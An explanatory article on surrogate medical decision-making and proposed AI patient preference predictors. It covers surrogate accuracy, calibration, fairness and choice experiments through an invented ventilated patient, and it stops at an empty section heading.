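# AI systems that speak or decide for patients who cannot: inferring and honouring their wishes in clinical care

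## Who decides for a patient who cannot, and what could a machine add?

Surrogate decision-making is the practice of making medical choices for a patient who can no longer make them. A close relative usually does this and should, according to medical ethics, choose as the patient would have. Many relatives do not know what the patient would have chosen, and since 2007 researchers have proposed computer systems to predict it. Early proposals used statistical models that predict a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Later ones use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which developers would adapt to a single patient using their emails, posts and medical records. These systems raise the technical problem of how to infer a patient's wishes from the records they left, and the moral problem of whether acting on that inference respects the patient.

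### An example

Walter Dunne, an invented patient, is a 74-year-old retired postal worker with chronic lung disease. An ambulance brings him to hospital unconscious with severe pneumonia. Doctors pass a tube into his windpipe and connect him to a ventilator, a machine that breathes for him. Ten days later he is still unconscious and cannot breathe without it.

The doctors see two options. They can cut an opening in his neck (a tracheostomy) for a longer-lasting tube and continue ventilation for weeks or months. They estimate that this would give him about a one in three chance of getting home, where he would probably need daily help. Or they can stop the ventilator and treat his pain and breathlessness, in which case they expect him to die within a day or so.

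Dunne never wrote down what he would want and never named anyone to speak for him. His daughter Carol, who lives nearby, wants to stop treatment. Three years ago, after visiting his brother in a nursing home, he told her he never wanted to end up like that. His son Martin wants to continue treatment, and points out that their father agreed to a risky heart operation at 70 and talked constantly about his granddaughter's graduation. There are also Dunne's medical record, eight years of email and a phone full of messages, none of which mentions a ventilator.

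### The terms, and the order of standards

Dunne lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. A patient without it is incapacitated. *What Counts as a Surrogate Decision?* explains that clinicians presume an adult has capacity until illness or behaviour gives them reason to doubt it. Capacity can differ from one decision to another and change over time. *It changes your mind*, a paper on dementia and decisions by proxy, gives the example of a person with dementia who may be unable to manage a complicated financial choice but able to decide how to spend the afternoon. Where some ability remains, a helper can support the patient in deciding. An unconscious man cannot decide even with help, so he needs a surrogate, a person who makes medical decisions for him and whom he chose beforehand or the law assigns.

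An advance directive is a document in which a person with capacity states future treatment wishes or names a surrogate. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* describes the three forms that American directives take. A living will gives instructions about treatment, a health care power of attorney names a surrogate, and a combined directive does both. Advance care planning is the conversations through which a person works out and records wishes for future care. It is separate from signing a directive, and people can do either without the other. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) adopts an international panel's 2017 definition, in which people identify their values, think through what serious illness would mean, discuss their goals with family and clinicians, and review the record regularly.

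Two standards tell a surrogate how to choose. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able. The best-interests standard means choosing what would be best for the patient. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the usual order in which surrogates should apply them:

1. Follow the wishes the patient expressed earlier, ideally in a directive or during advance care planning.
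2. Failing that, follow the patient's presumed wishes, reconstructed from their values, past choices and remarks on related subjects.
3. If the patient never had capacity, or nobody knows anything of their preferences or values, choose what is in their best interests.

Expressed wishes come first partly because they are better evidence and partly because stating them was itself an act of choice. Dunne expressed none about ventilation. His remark about the nursing home was about a way of living, and his consent to heart surgery was about a different risk at a different age. Both are evidence of his presumed wishes, which Carol and Martin disagree about and which a predictive system would try to infer.

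The boundary between presumed wishes and best interests is not firm. On the podcast GeriPal (2024), David Wendler, a philosopher at the US National Institutes of Health, said that the choice between them depends on how confident we are about what the patient would want. If everyone knows that a man refused blood transfusions all his life, respecting him means not giving him one. If the evidence of his wishes is thin, Wendler would give more weight to his best interests. But the cases that trouble doctors are usually those where the patient's best interests are unclear, and even experienced intensive care specialists can disagree about them. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, note that many people treat what a person prefers as strong evidence of what is good for them. Better knowledge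 of Dunne's preferences would therefore help his children whichever standard they applied.

### How often someone else must decide

Incapacity is common in hospitals. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, combined 58 studies and found that 34% of patients in medical settings (confidence interval 25% to 44%) and 45% in psychiatric settings lacked the capacity to consent to treatment or admission. They thought clinicians probably overestimate their patients' capacity. The need for a surrogate is greater among older people in hospital, and Clayton and colleagues cite research in which at least half required one. It is greatest in intensive care. Most deaths there follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and according to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples' knowledge of each other's wishes, only a very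 small fraction of patients can take part in those decisions.

Most of these patients have left no instructions. *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 US adults in September 2025, in which 31% had a living will or other advance directive. The share rose with age, from 44% among people in their sixties to 64% among those in their seventies and about 80% among those older still. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units*, a review of 17 studies, found directives among 49% of critically ill patients in North America, 13% in Central Europe and 4% or less in every other region it covered.

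Even when a patient has a directive, it may not be usable. The same review describes hospitals losing documents or receiving them late, and one survey in which 91% of healthcare workers did not regularly check whether a patient had a directive. The wording can also cause problems. *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke* (Alonso, Dörr and Szabo, 2017) examined the directives of patients who died on a German stroke unit, and warns that standardised forms often fail to support the patient's autonomy. For example, if Dunne had signed a form refusing machines "if there is no hope of recovery", his children would still have to decide whether one chance in three counts as hope.

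Conversation might fill the gap, but parents and children differ on how often it happens. Lin and Horowitz found that 66% of parents aged 65 and over said they had shared their wishes for medical care with their adult children. Of adults under 65 with a parent aged 65 or over, 50% said a parent had done so. The parents and children were not matched by family, and a parent may have told one child but not another. Still, the difference suggests that some parents believe they have settled the matter when their children do not remember hearing about it.

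### How well surrogates guess

Researchers measure a surrogate's accuracy by describing an imaginary illness to a patient and asking which treatments the patient would want. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answers to the same scenario, then count the matches. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), the standard summary, is a systematic review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios about end-of-life treatment and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's treatment preferences.

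A figure of 68% is harder to interpret than it looks, because a guesser who knows nothing about the individual can also score well. In *Older patients and intensive care*, a study that asked older patients about five life-sustaining measures, 74.4% would accept admission to intensive care. Anyone who guessed "yes" for every one of those patients would have been right 74.4% of the time. On artificial nutrition, which 46.6% would accept, guessing "no" for everybody would have scored only 53.4%. For this reason several accuracy studies also report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that strips out the agreement chance alone would produce:

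κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose patients say yes to a treatment 70% of the time, and surrogates predict yes equally often. They would then agree by chance 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). An observed agreement of 68% gives a kappa of about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some of a surrogate's apparent knowledge of a patient may therefore be knowledge of what most people say.

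Wendler thinks the average overstates surrogates' accuracy for another reason. On GeriPal, he said the pooled data include easy scenarios, such as whether to stop a haemorrhage in a young person who would then recover fully. For hard ones, such as whether to put someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease on a ventilator, he estimated accuracy at close to 50%, about the same as chance.

Later research has found a similar average, but results vary widely. Across the dementia-related studies that Clayton and colleagues collected, the median agreement was 71%. Half the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from small or unusual comparisons. The 100% comes from a study of 14 pairs in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. All of those surrogates predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only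 a verbal description.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking helps surrogates predict what a patient would want. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, which Clayton and colleagues include, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. In a study of 2,750 couples, such discussion made surrogates less likely to say they did not know, but no less likely to be wrong. Detailed discussion may help where a general chat does not. However, the patients in the 1998 study had not been assigned to talk, and families who discuss death in detail may understand each other better anyway.

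All of these studies score the surrogate against what the patient says about an imagined illness, but people are often poor at predicting what they will want once ill. This weakness would carry over to a machine. Checking against real decisions is harder still because, as Wendler observed, researchers can ask only the patients who survived and recovered enough to answer, and the decision itself helped determine which patients did.

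When surrogates err, they seem to lean towards their own preferences. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026 and summarised in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Nearly 6,000 people read two short descriptions of an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness, one with dementia and one without, and said what the patient's surrogate should do. They endorsed life-sustaining treatment for 21.5% of the patients with dementia and 39.8% of the others. People who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Even when the patient had a written directive asking for life-sustaining treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia, about the same as the overall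 gap.

*How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey by members of the same team, shows more precisely when a surrogate's own wishes affect the decision. The survey randomly varied what the patient had put in writing. Some patients had requested life-extending treatment, some had requested comfort care, some had thought about it and remained unsure, and some had never considered the question. When the patient was unsure, respondents tended to choose what they would want for themselves. The respondents were members of the public reading a paragraph, not deciding for a real parent, and they had little information about the prognosis, so the percentages should not be applied to real wards. Even so, Carol and Martin may each, in good faith, be attributing their own view of a life worth living to their father.

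### What deciding does to the surrogate

Surrogates' distress, like their inaccuracy, is a reason to want an alternative. Wendler and Rid's *Systematic Review* (2011) covered 40 studies of people who had made treatment decisions for others. According to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*, the studies included 2,854 surrogates, and most of the information was collected months or years after the decision. At least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had made the right choice, often for months and sometimes for years. Wendler recalled on GeriPal a surrogate who remembered the day a doctor "asked me if I wanted to kill my dad today".

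It is hard to tell how much of this burden comes from deciding and how much from watching a parent die, but some evidence suggests that deciding contributes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which post-traumatic stress reactions were common among relatives of intensive care patients, and especially common among those who had taken part in end-of-life decisions. Wendler and Rid also found that knowing what the patient wanted eased the burden, which is the main reason to hope that a good prediction would ease it too. Some surrogates, however, drew satisfaction from having supported the patient.

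Patients may have reasons for wanting a relative to decide, regardless of how accurately the relative can predict their wishes. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1% of those interviewed preferred to leave the decision about life-sustaining measures to someone else, and they named doctors and family members equally often. Only about half of the patients were thinking clearly enough to be interviewed. Even so, a patient who wants a daughter to decide may not be asking her to predict what the patient would choose.

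### What a machine could add

Supporters hope that a system could predict a patient's wishes better than a relative can and spare the relative some of the guilt. They also expect savings from avoiding unwanted treatment. The patient preference predictor (PPP) would base its predictions on statistics from similar people, while the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would use a language model built on the patient's own data. Refolo and colleagues, reviewing the arguments in 2025, knew of no working prototype in clinical practice. A year later, Funer and Hempeler described the first studies of technical feasibility as under way.

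Machine ethics studies how to build machines that act rightly when their output has moral consequences. Much of the field concerns which moral theory, or whose moral judgments, a machine should follow. Medicine narrows the problem because the order of standards already sets the goal, which is to act on this patient's values, whether or not the family, the hospital or the developer shares them. This is a problem of value learning, which means inferring what a person wants from their choices, words or behaviour so that a machine can act on it. For Dunne, the system would infer his values from the heart operation, the remark about his brother, and eight years of email about other things.

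A system could use what it infers to predict a patient's wishes, recommend a treatment, or make the decision itself. These uses need to be considered separately because an objection that rules out one may not apply to another. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) makes a related distinction for human surrogates, between reporting what a patient wanted and making a genuine decision.

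A predictive system would give Dunne's family and doctors an estimate, such as a 70% chance that he would refuse the tracheostomy, to consider alongside what they already know. Most objections at this stage concern whether the estimate is right and how the developer obtained it. Refolo and colleagues cite critics who worry about biased medical data, assumptions drawn from a patient's social group, and the privacy of the records. Researchers can test some of these concerns directly by comparing predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity, as they do with relatives' predictions.

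The 70% prediction cannot support a recommendation until someone judges how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that letting Dunne die when he would have wanted treatment is *k* times as bad as treating him when he would have refused. Stopping the ventilator then has the lower expected harm only if the probability that he would refuse exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the prediction supports stopping. If wrongly letting him die is four times as bad, the threshold is 80% and the same prediction supports continuing. A system that printed only "stop ventilation" would hide the value of *k* it had used, so Carol and Martin could not tell whether they disagreed with its prediction about their father or with its weighing of the two mistakes.

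A deciding system would choose the treatment itself. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to give an algorithm decision-making authority, ahead of family members, when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. Such a system would ease the burden on relatives the most, but it would also exclude them. Critics in Refolo and colleagues' review therefore fear that families would lose their part in shared decisions and that machines would introduce a new paternalism. Making the system more accurate would not resolve their objection, which is about who may end Dunne's ventilation and who is accountable for it afterwards.

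## Can a patient's choice be predicted from people like them?

### From one rule for everybody to a profile of the patient

The patient preference predictor began in 2007 as one rule for every patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, proposed a "population-based treatment indicator", a database showing doctors which treatment people similar to their patient would want. Their example was a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A doctor would enter those facts and learn what share of such men would refuse antibiotics. The researchers found no data detailed enough to build this, so they tested a much cruder version, a single rule derived from surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is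 at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that the patient would refuse it otherwise.

They applied the rule to scenarios from earlier studies of surrogates. It matched the patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates matched them in 78.4%, so people who knew the patient did no better than a rule based only on the prognosis. Both figures are well above the 68% average for surrogates, probably because the scenarios the researchers could score were easier. Many concerned the patient's current health, or familiar subjects such as coma and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. The test was also rough, because the researchers assumed that the rule predicts refusal whenever a scenario described recovery only as "unlikely".

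The rule predicts that Walter Dunne would want the tracheostomy, because his one-in-three chance of getting home is far above 1%. It would predict the same for anyone with that prognosis, including a man who had sworn never to depend on daily help.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler published a formal proposal for a PPP, which was meant to supply the missing detail. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, Rid and Wendler started from evidence that treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education and religion. They suggested using large surveys to record these characteristics along with people's health, general values and relevant experiences, and to ask people what treatment they would want in a range of imagined illnesses.

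Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, proposed replacing the survey with existing records. Their "autonomy algorithm" would apply machine learning to health records and social media. For a patient who has lost their speech to brain cancer and might regain it through a risky operation, the algorithm would learn from the records of patients who faced a similarly risky operation but could still say what they wanted. It would then estimate the probability that this patient would agree. Lamanna and Byrne admit that this requires access to a whole population's records in machine-readable form. They were optimistic about accuracy because some studies had found that predicting the majority's choice works as well as asking a surrogate. On that evidence, a model that added even two informative facts, such as age and marital status, should do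 better than a surrogate.

To provoke discussion, *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional system called Caredecider, which shows how much such facts can matter. A middle-aged woman is in a coma after a car accident, with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had earlier signed a form naming Caredecider as her proxy and had told it that she was strongly religious. In its database, 97% of strongly religious people want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances, and it reports with 94% confidence that she does too. The 2007 rule would predict that she would refuse, since most Americans do not want treatment in a permanent coma. Both predictions are based on "people like her", but the 2007 rule compares her with Americans in general, while Caredecider compares her with its other religious users. The prediction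 therefore depends on the choice of comparison group, and a doctor who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much that choice affected it.

### How a survey becomes a probability

Bravo and Bernier (2026), in *Enjeux éthiques à l’utilisation éventuelle de prédicteurs des préférences du patient*, call the PPP an actuarial method, because it works from measured characteristics to a probability, much as an insurer does. In its simplest form the method has five steps:

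1. Researchers recruit a large sample of people who have capacity. They record each person's characteristics, describe an illness in which the person could no longer decide, and ask whether he or she would accept a particular treatment.
2. They code the answers as numbers, for example 1 for accepting the treatment and 0 for refusing it.
3. A computer finds the weights that best connect the characteristics to the choices.
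4. The researchers test the resulting equation on people whose answers played no part in step 3.
5. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and the equation returns a probability.

A common form of the equation is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of accepting the treatment, each x is a characteristic, each b is its weight, and b₀ is a constant. Suppose a survey about a tracheostomy with Dunne's prognosis gave a constant of 0.25 and weights of −0.60 for being in one's seventies and −0.50 for chronic lung disease. Dunne's total would be −0.85, which makes p about 0.30, so the predicted chance that he would refuse would be about 70%.

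That number would be the same for every man in his seventies with chronic lung disease. Dunne's remark about the nursing home and his consent to heart surgery could not change it unless the survey asked about comparable experiences. Machine-learning methods can handle many more characteristics and detect combinations, such as a belief that matters only among older people, but they too can use only what somebody recorded.

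What the model predicts also depends on the data it uses. Bravo and Bernier point out that Rid and Wendler's survey would collect people's stated preferences about imagined situations, whereas an algorithm built on medical records would use the treatments patients actually received. Survey answers may be poorly thought out because nothing depends on them, while the treatments in medical records were really given but had causes other than the patient's wishes. Lamanna and Byrne cite a prostate cancer study in which the best predictor of a man's treatment was the specialty of the doctor he saw. Men who saw urologists tended to have surgery, and men who saw radiation oncologists tended to have radiotherapy. A model trained on those records could predict treatment well but reveal little about what the men wanted.

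### The Swiss proof of concept

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes the history of these proposals as a race towards increasingly complex models, driven by the assumption that more data will bring predictions closer to what patients want. The first machine-learning PPP offers some evidence on that assumption. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to try to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

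The researchers trained three models on progressively more personal information. They assessed the models by fivefold cross-validation, in which they divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. The best mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three models outperformed the participants' partners. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study, adds details of the data and approximate figures for the partners and two of the models. About 800 participants had a partner who also answered.

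| Predictor | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Personal acquaintance | About 58% |
| Demographic model | Age, sex, children, marital status, place of residence | Above 60% |
| Clinical model | The same, plus illnesses, smoking, body mass index and use of healthcare | Higher than the partners |
| Personalised model | The same, plus values, prayer, loneliness and personality | About 70% |

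More personal data helped, since the personalised model was the most accurate. But according to Code & Cure, demographic facts such as age and sex contributed more to the predictions than medical history and stated values did. Those values included how much a person minded being a burden or dying alone, which one might expect to matter more than how many children they had. Perhaps such general values are too loosely connected to a question about CPR, and more specific ones would predict the answer better.

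The partners' 58% may also be misleading, because many of them answered "don't know" and the researchers may have counted those answers as mistakes. Suppose they did, and that of 100 partners, 58 were right, 22 were wrong and 20 did not know. Those who gave an answer would have been right 72.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best model. A partner who admits not knowing is also less dangerous than one who guesses wrongly, because the doctors can look for other evidence.

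### Accuracy and the base rate

A model's accuracy, like a surrogate's, means little without the base rate, the share of people who make a given choice. If 62 of 100 people want CPR, answering "yes" for everybody is right 62% of the time. Partners who scored 58% would do worse than that, and a model that scored 63% would do only slightly better.

The base rate appears to be slightly higher among older Swiss adults. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 1,469 people aged 58 and over in the Swiss part of the same survey and found that 65.2% wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the people in Starke's study, always answering "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model would then have been about five percentage points more accurate than that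 rule, and a demographic model with accuracy in the low sixties would not have beaten it. The best model would still have predicted people's choices better than their partners did, but always answering "yes" could have done so too.

Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. Take the same 100 people, of whom 62 want CPR and 38 do not, and compare three invented predictors:

| Predictor | Correct predictions | People wrongly denied CPR | People given unwanted CPR |
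|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Model A | 70 | 6 | 24 |
| Model B | 70 | 18 | 12 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but B would wrongly deny CPR to three times as many people. Suppose that denying someone CPR they wanted is four times as bad as giving someone CPR they did not want. If the lesser mistake counts as one unit of harm, model B causes 84 units, model A causes 48, and always answering "yes" causes 38. Always answering "yes" therefore causes the least harm, even though it is the least accurate of the three. A hospital deciding whether to act on a model's answers would need to know how many errors of each kind the model makes.

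Base rates also make it misleading to compare accuracies from studies of different treatments. Starke and colleagues report that their models matched or beat typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy, but those estimates pool many treatments and illnesses, some much easier to predict than others. The surrogates in the 2007 comparison scored 78% rather than 68% because the scenarios were different, not because they knew their relatives better. One fairer measure is the share of the majority rule's errors that a predictor removes. Against a base rate of 65.2%, an accuracy of 70.6% removes about 16% of them (5.4 out of 34.8). A model with 92% accuracy on a treatment that 90% of people refuse would remove 20%, only slightly more despite its much higher accuracy.

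Bravo, Bernier and Trottier (2026), in *Éclairer la prise de décision substituée par des prédicteurs des préférences*, used an existing survey to build a prototype model that predicts whether a person would want medical aid in dying after losing capacity. They describe the model as excellent at distinguishing those who would from those who would not. But one of its inputs is the person's attitude to extending medical aid in dying to incapacitated people, which comes close to asking the question itself. This makes the model hard to compare with other prototypes, and its performance is little evidence of how well age, sex and religion would predict a choice about ventilation.

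Even if a model predicted the Swiss survey answers perfectly, a doctor might still not know what to do. Participants said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, but the question didn't describe the life that might follow or mention comfort care as an alternative. Meier and colleagues think this wording may have pushed people towards "yes". Most participants also misjudged how often people survive CPR. Fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive it outside hospital, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range of 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for health and social differences. A model trained on these answers would reproduce choices that better information might have changed.

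Patients' preferences also depend on the likely outcome of treatment. In Vilpert, Meier and colleagues' *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (2023), most older Swiss adults wanted CPR, but most would also forgo life-prolonging treatment if it carried a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A predictor trained on the answers about CPR could be wrong about a patient facing that risk.

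### Calibration

A family can weigh the two kinds of mistake for themselves only if the model gives them a probability they can trust. The model must therefore be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people make the choice. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of refusing a treatment, about 70 of them would refuse it.

Suppose Dunne's family have settled on the 80% threshold for stopping his ventilator. An overconfident model might give a 90% chance of refusal for a group of patients that includes Dunne, when only 70% of them would refuse. The family would then stop the ventilator when, by their own standard, they should have continued. Nobody could detect the error from Dunne's case alone. Checking Caredecider's 94% would likewise require collecting many patients to whom it had given about that figure and counting how many wanted treatment.

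If 62% of people want CPR, a model that predicts 62% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another. A good predictor must also discriminate, by giving higher probabilities to people who want the treatment than to those who do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who wants the treatment above a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

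Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own pain, function or quality of life after treatment, most often orthopaedic surgery. They regard this as the core of a PPP's task, and one that can be checked, because patients who have capacity can report whether the prediction was right. The median of the studies' best AUROCs was 0.77. Only 24 studies checked calibration, and only one tested its model on data from another source. In studies that ranked inputs by importance, the patient's own ratings before treatment usually came first or second, ahead of age and sex. This differs from the Swiss result, perhaps because ratings of knee pain before and after surgery are closely related. Personal information may help most when it closely resembles what the model has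 to predict.

### Fairness between groups

A model's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority. Suppose a model is right for 72% of 900 people from a majority group and 50% of 100 people from a minority. Its overall accuracy is 69.8%, even though its predictions for the minority are no better than a coin toss. This can happen when the data include few or no people from a group. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that their rule could not reflect cultural and religious groups whose wishes differ from those of the general public. The Swiss survey may under-represent people in very poor health or in nursing homes, who are among the most likely to need a surrogate.

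Data can include a group and still misrepresent what its members want. McElfresh and colleagues feared that Caredecider would most harm people who were already disadvantaged, such as those without health insurance or access to a doctor. If poorer patients received less treatment because they could not get it, a model trained on their records might predict that such patients prefer less. Lamanna and Byrne describe a similar danger for patients with little understanding of health information. If these patients have tended to choose a less effective treatment, the algorithm will predict that the next such patient wants it too, and doctors who follow the prediction will add another example of that choice to the records.

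Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, a conceptual analysis that does not test a working system, applies this concern to "do not resuscitate" (DNR) orders, which forbid CPR. The paper cites American research in which Black and Hispanic patients had DNR orders less often than white patients, and attributes the gap to both historical mistrust and cultural differences. If some Black patients lack a DNR order because no doctor they trusted ever discussed one with them, a model trained on the records will underestimate how many would refuse CPR. But where the gap reflects a real wish for treatment, correcting it would override that wish. No one can tell from the records alone how much each cause contributes.

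Standard definitions of fairness work badly when groups differ in how often their members want a DNR order. Demographic parity requires a system to recommend DNR orders at the same rate in every group. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group want a DNR order and 20 of 100 in another. If the system recommends 30 in each, at least 10 people in the second group get a recommendation they would reject, and at least 10 in the first miss one they would want. Another definition, equalised odds, requires equal error rates across groups, so it can accommodate a real difference in wishes. Ahmad objects that it does not account for one error being worse than the other. A mistaken DNR order can cause a death, whereas doctors and relatives can still reconsider after a mistaken decision to treat. He therefore proposes penalising mistaken DNR recommendations more heavily when training the model.

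Mistakenly withholding CPR is worse than mistakenly giving it, but building that difference into training spoils the model's calibration. Suppose p is the true probability that a patient wants a DNR order, and training (with the usual logarithmic penalty) counts errors about people who want CPR *k* times as heavily. The model will then tend to output p / (p + *k*(1 − p)). If the true probability is 70% and *k* is 4, it outputs about 37%, and a family reading that number would think the patient probably wanted CPR. It would be better to train the model without the extra weight and apply the weight openly when deciding how high the probability must be before anyone acts on it. The right weight also depends on the patient, since mistakenly withholding CPR does less harm when CPR would almost certainly have failed.

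### Compared with whom?

Supporters reply that human surrogates are biased too. Lamanna and Byrne argue that a properly implemented algorithm would avoid human decision-makers' projections and misunderstandings, and the experiments by Nicholas and colleagues suggest that surrogates lean towards what they would want for themselves. Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did. Rejecting an algorithm because it is biased would therefore leave the prediction to people who are also biased.

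The reply is fair, but it does not show that the algorithm's bias is smaller or less harmful. Relatives' errors differ from family to family, and another relative may notice them. Carol and Martin Dunne, for example, each think they have noticed the other's. A model used across many hospitals would repeat the same error for every patient with the same characteristics. But researchers can find and correct a repeated error more easily than thousands of private ones, if they look for it. Only six of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed explicitly considered fairness. One of them borrowed a guideline from American employment law and treated a model as fair if its performance in each group was within 20% of its performance in the others. A model that was 70% accurate for one group and 56% accurate for another would meet that standard.

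Comparing surrogates and the model directly would settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would recruit seriously ill patients who still have capacity, explain the treatments and their likely results, and record what each patient would choose. The patient's actual surrogate and the model would each predict those choices, and the surrogate would predict again after seeing the model's estimate. For each group of patients, the researchers would report both kinds of error, the model's calibration, how often surrogates said they did not know, and how well the majority rule performed. If the model made fewer serious errors than surrogates in every group, the objection from bias would be much weaker. If it did so only on average, a hospital would have reason to limit its use to the groups in which it did better.

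Such a study would have to be large. When the true accuracy is about 70%, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points for a sample of 800 people but roughly 13 for a group of 50. The Swiss sample was big enough to compare the models with partners overall. Researchers would have to deliberately recruit minorities, nursing-home residents and the very ill to learn whether the same result holds for them.

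## Can a system learn a patient's values by questioning them in advance?

Carol and Martin Dunne cannot learn from a survey of other people how their father would weigh a longer life against needing daily help. He could have told them if somebody had asked while he was well. Several research groups are testing systems that ask people about hypothetical choices while they still have capacity. The systems infer from the answers what matters to each person, and predict what that person would choose in a case they were not asked about.

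### How choices reveal weights

The standard tool for this is the discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in listed features, so that researchers can estimate how much weight people give each feature. Suppose Walter Dunne's doctor had asked him, two years before his pneumonia, to choose between two imagined futures. In option A he lives 24 months and needs help with washing and dressing every day. In option B he lives 12 months and needs no help. Dunne picks B, so 12 extra months are not enough to make up for needing daily help. The doctor then raises A to 36 months, and Dunne picks A. So avoiding daily help seems to be worth between 12 and 24 months of life to him, and another question with A at 30 months would narrow the range.

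People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so researchers usually treat each answer as evidence about the weights and not as a strict limit. They give each option a utility, a score that adds up its features multiplied by their weights. For Dunne it might be:

U = 0.10 × (months of life) − 0.25 × (days of help per week)

The logit model then turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

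P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

In the doctor's first question, A scores 2.4 − 1.75 = 0.65 and B scores 1.2. The difference of −0.55 gives Dunne a 37% chance of choosing A. Increasing A to 36 months raises its score to 1.85 and the chance that he chooses it to 66%.

A computer finds the weights by searching for those that make his answers most probable. With the weights above, the probability of his two answers together is 0.63 × 0.66, or about 0.42. If the weight on help were only −0.05, that probability would be about 0.27, so the larger weight fits his answers better. Two answers are too few to determine the weights reliably, so real surveys include many more questions.

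The ratio of the weights, 0.25 to 0.10, gives the trade-off: Dunne would give up about two and a half months of life to avoid needing help on one more day each week. Larger weights mean more consistent choices. Doubling both would leave the trade-off unchanged but cut his chance of choosing A in the first question from 37% to 25%.

The patient preference predictor uses the same curve, but its features describe the patient, such as his age or lung disease, whereas the features here describe the options and the weights are specific to Dunne.

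Getting from the weights to the decision about his tracheostomy takes further assumptions. Suppose treatment has a one in three chance of success, and that he would live 24 months with daily help if it succeeded and two months on a ventilator if it failed. Averaging the two outcomes gives continued treatment a score of about −0.82, against zero for stopping, and the model predicts a 69% chance that he would refuse. But the equation subtracts the full penalty for dependence whether it lasts two months or two years. An equation that subtracted a penalty for each month of dependence could give the same probability for the doctor's first question but predict a 56% chance that he would accept the tracheostomy. To learn which equation fits him, the doctor would have to ask about short periods of dependence as well as long ones.

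### GPT-4 and simulated patients

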